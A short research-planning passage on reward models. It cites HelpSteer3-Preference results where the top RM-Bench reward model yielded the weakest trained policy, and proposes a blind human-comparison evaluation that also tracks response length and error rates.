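A reward model can accurately pick the better of two existing responses and still give poor guidance when a policy is trained to maximize its score. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used three scalar reward models separately to train the same policy. The one with the highest RM-Bench score, 82.4, produced the weakest policy, which scored 69.8 on Arena Hard. An older reward model that scored only 70.7 on RM-Bench produced a policy that scored 80.7 on Arena Hard.

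Each reward model should train a copy of the same policy, with the same prompts and number of steps. People should then compare the policies' responses without knowing which policy wrote which. Detecting a 55% to 45% preference takes about 800 comparisons, not counting ties. The project should also record the length of the responses and how often they contain errors. If training on the justifications raises a reward model's accuracy on the test pairs but people don't prefer the resulting policy, the justifications haven't made the reward model more useful.
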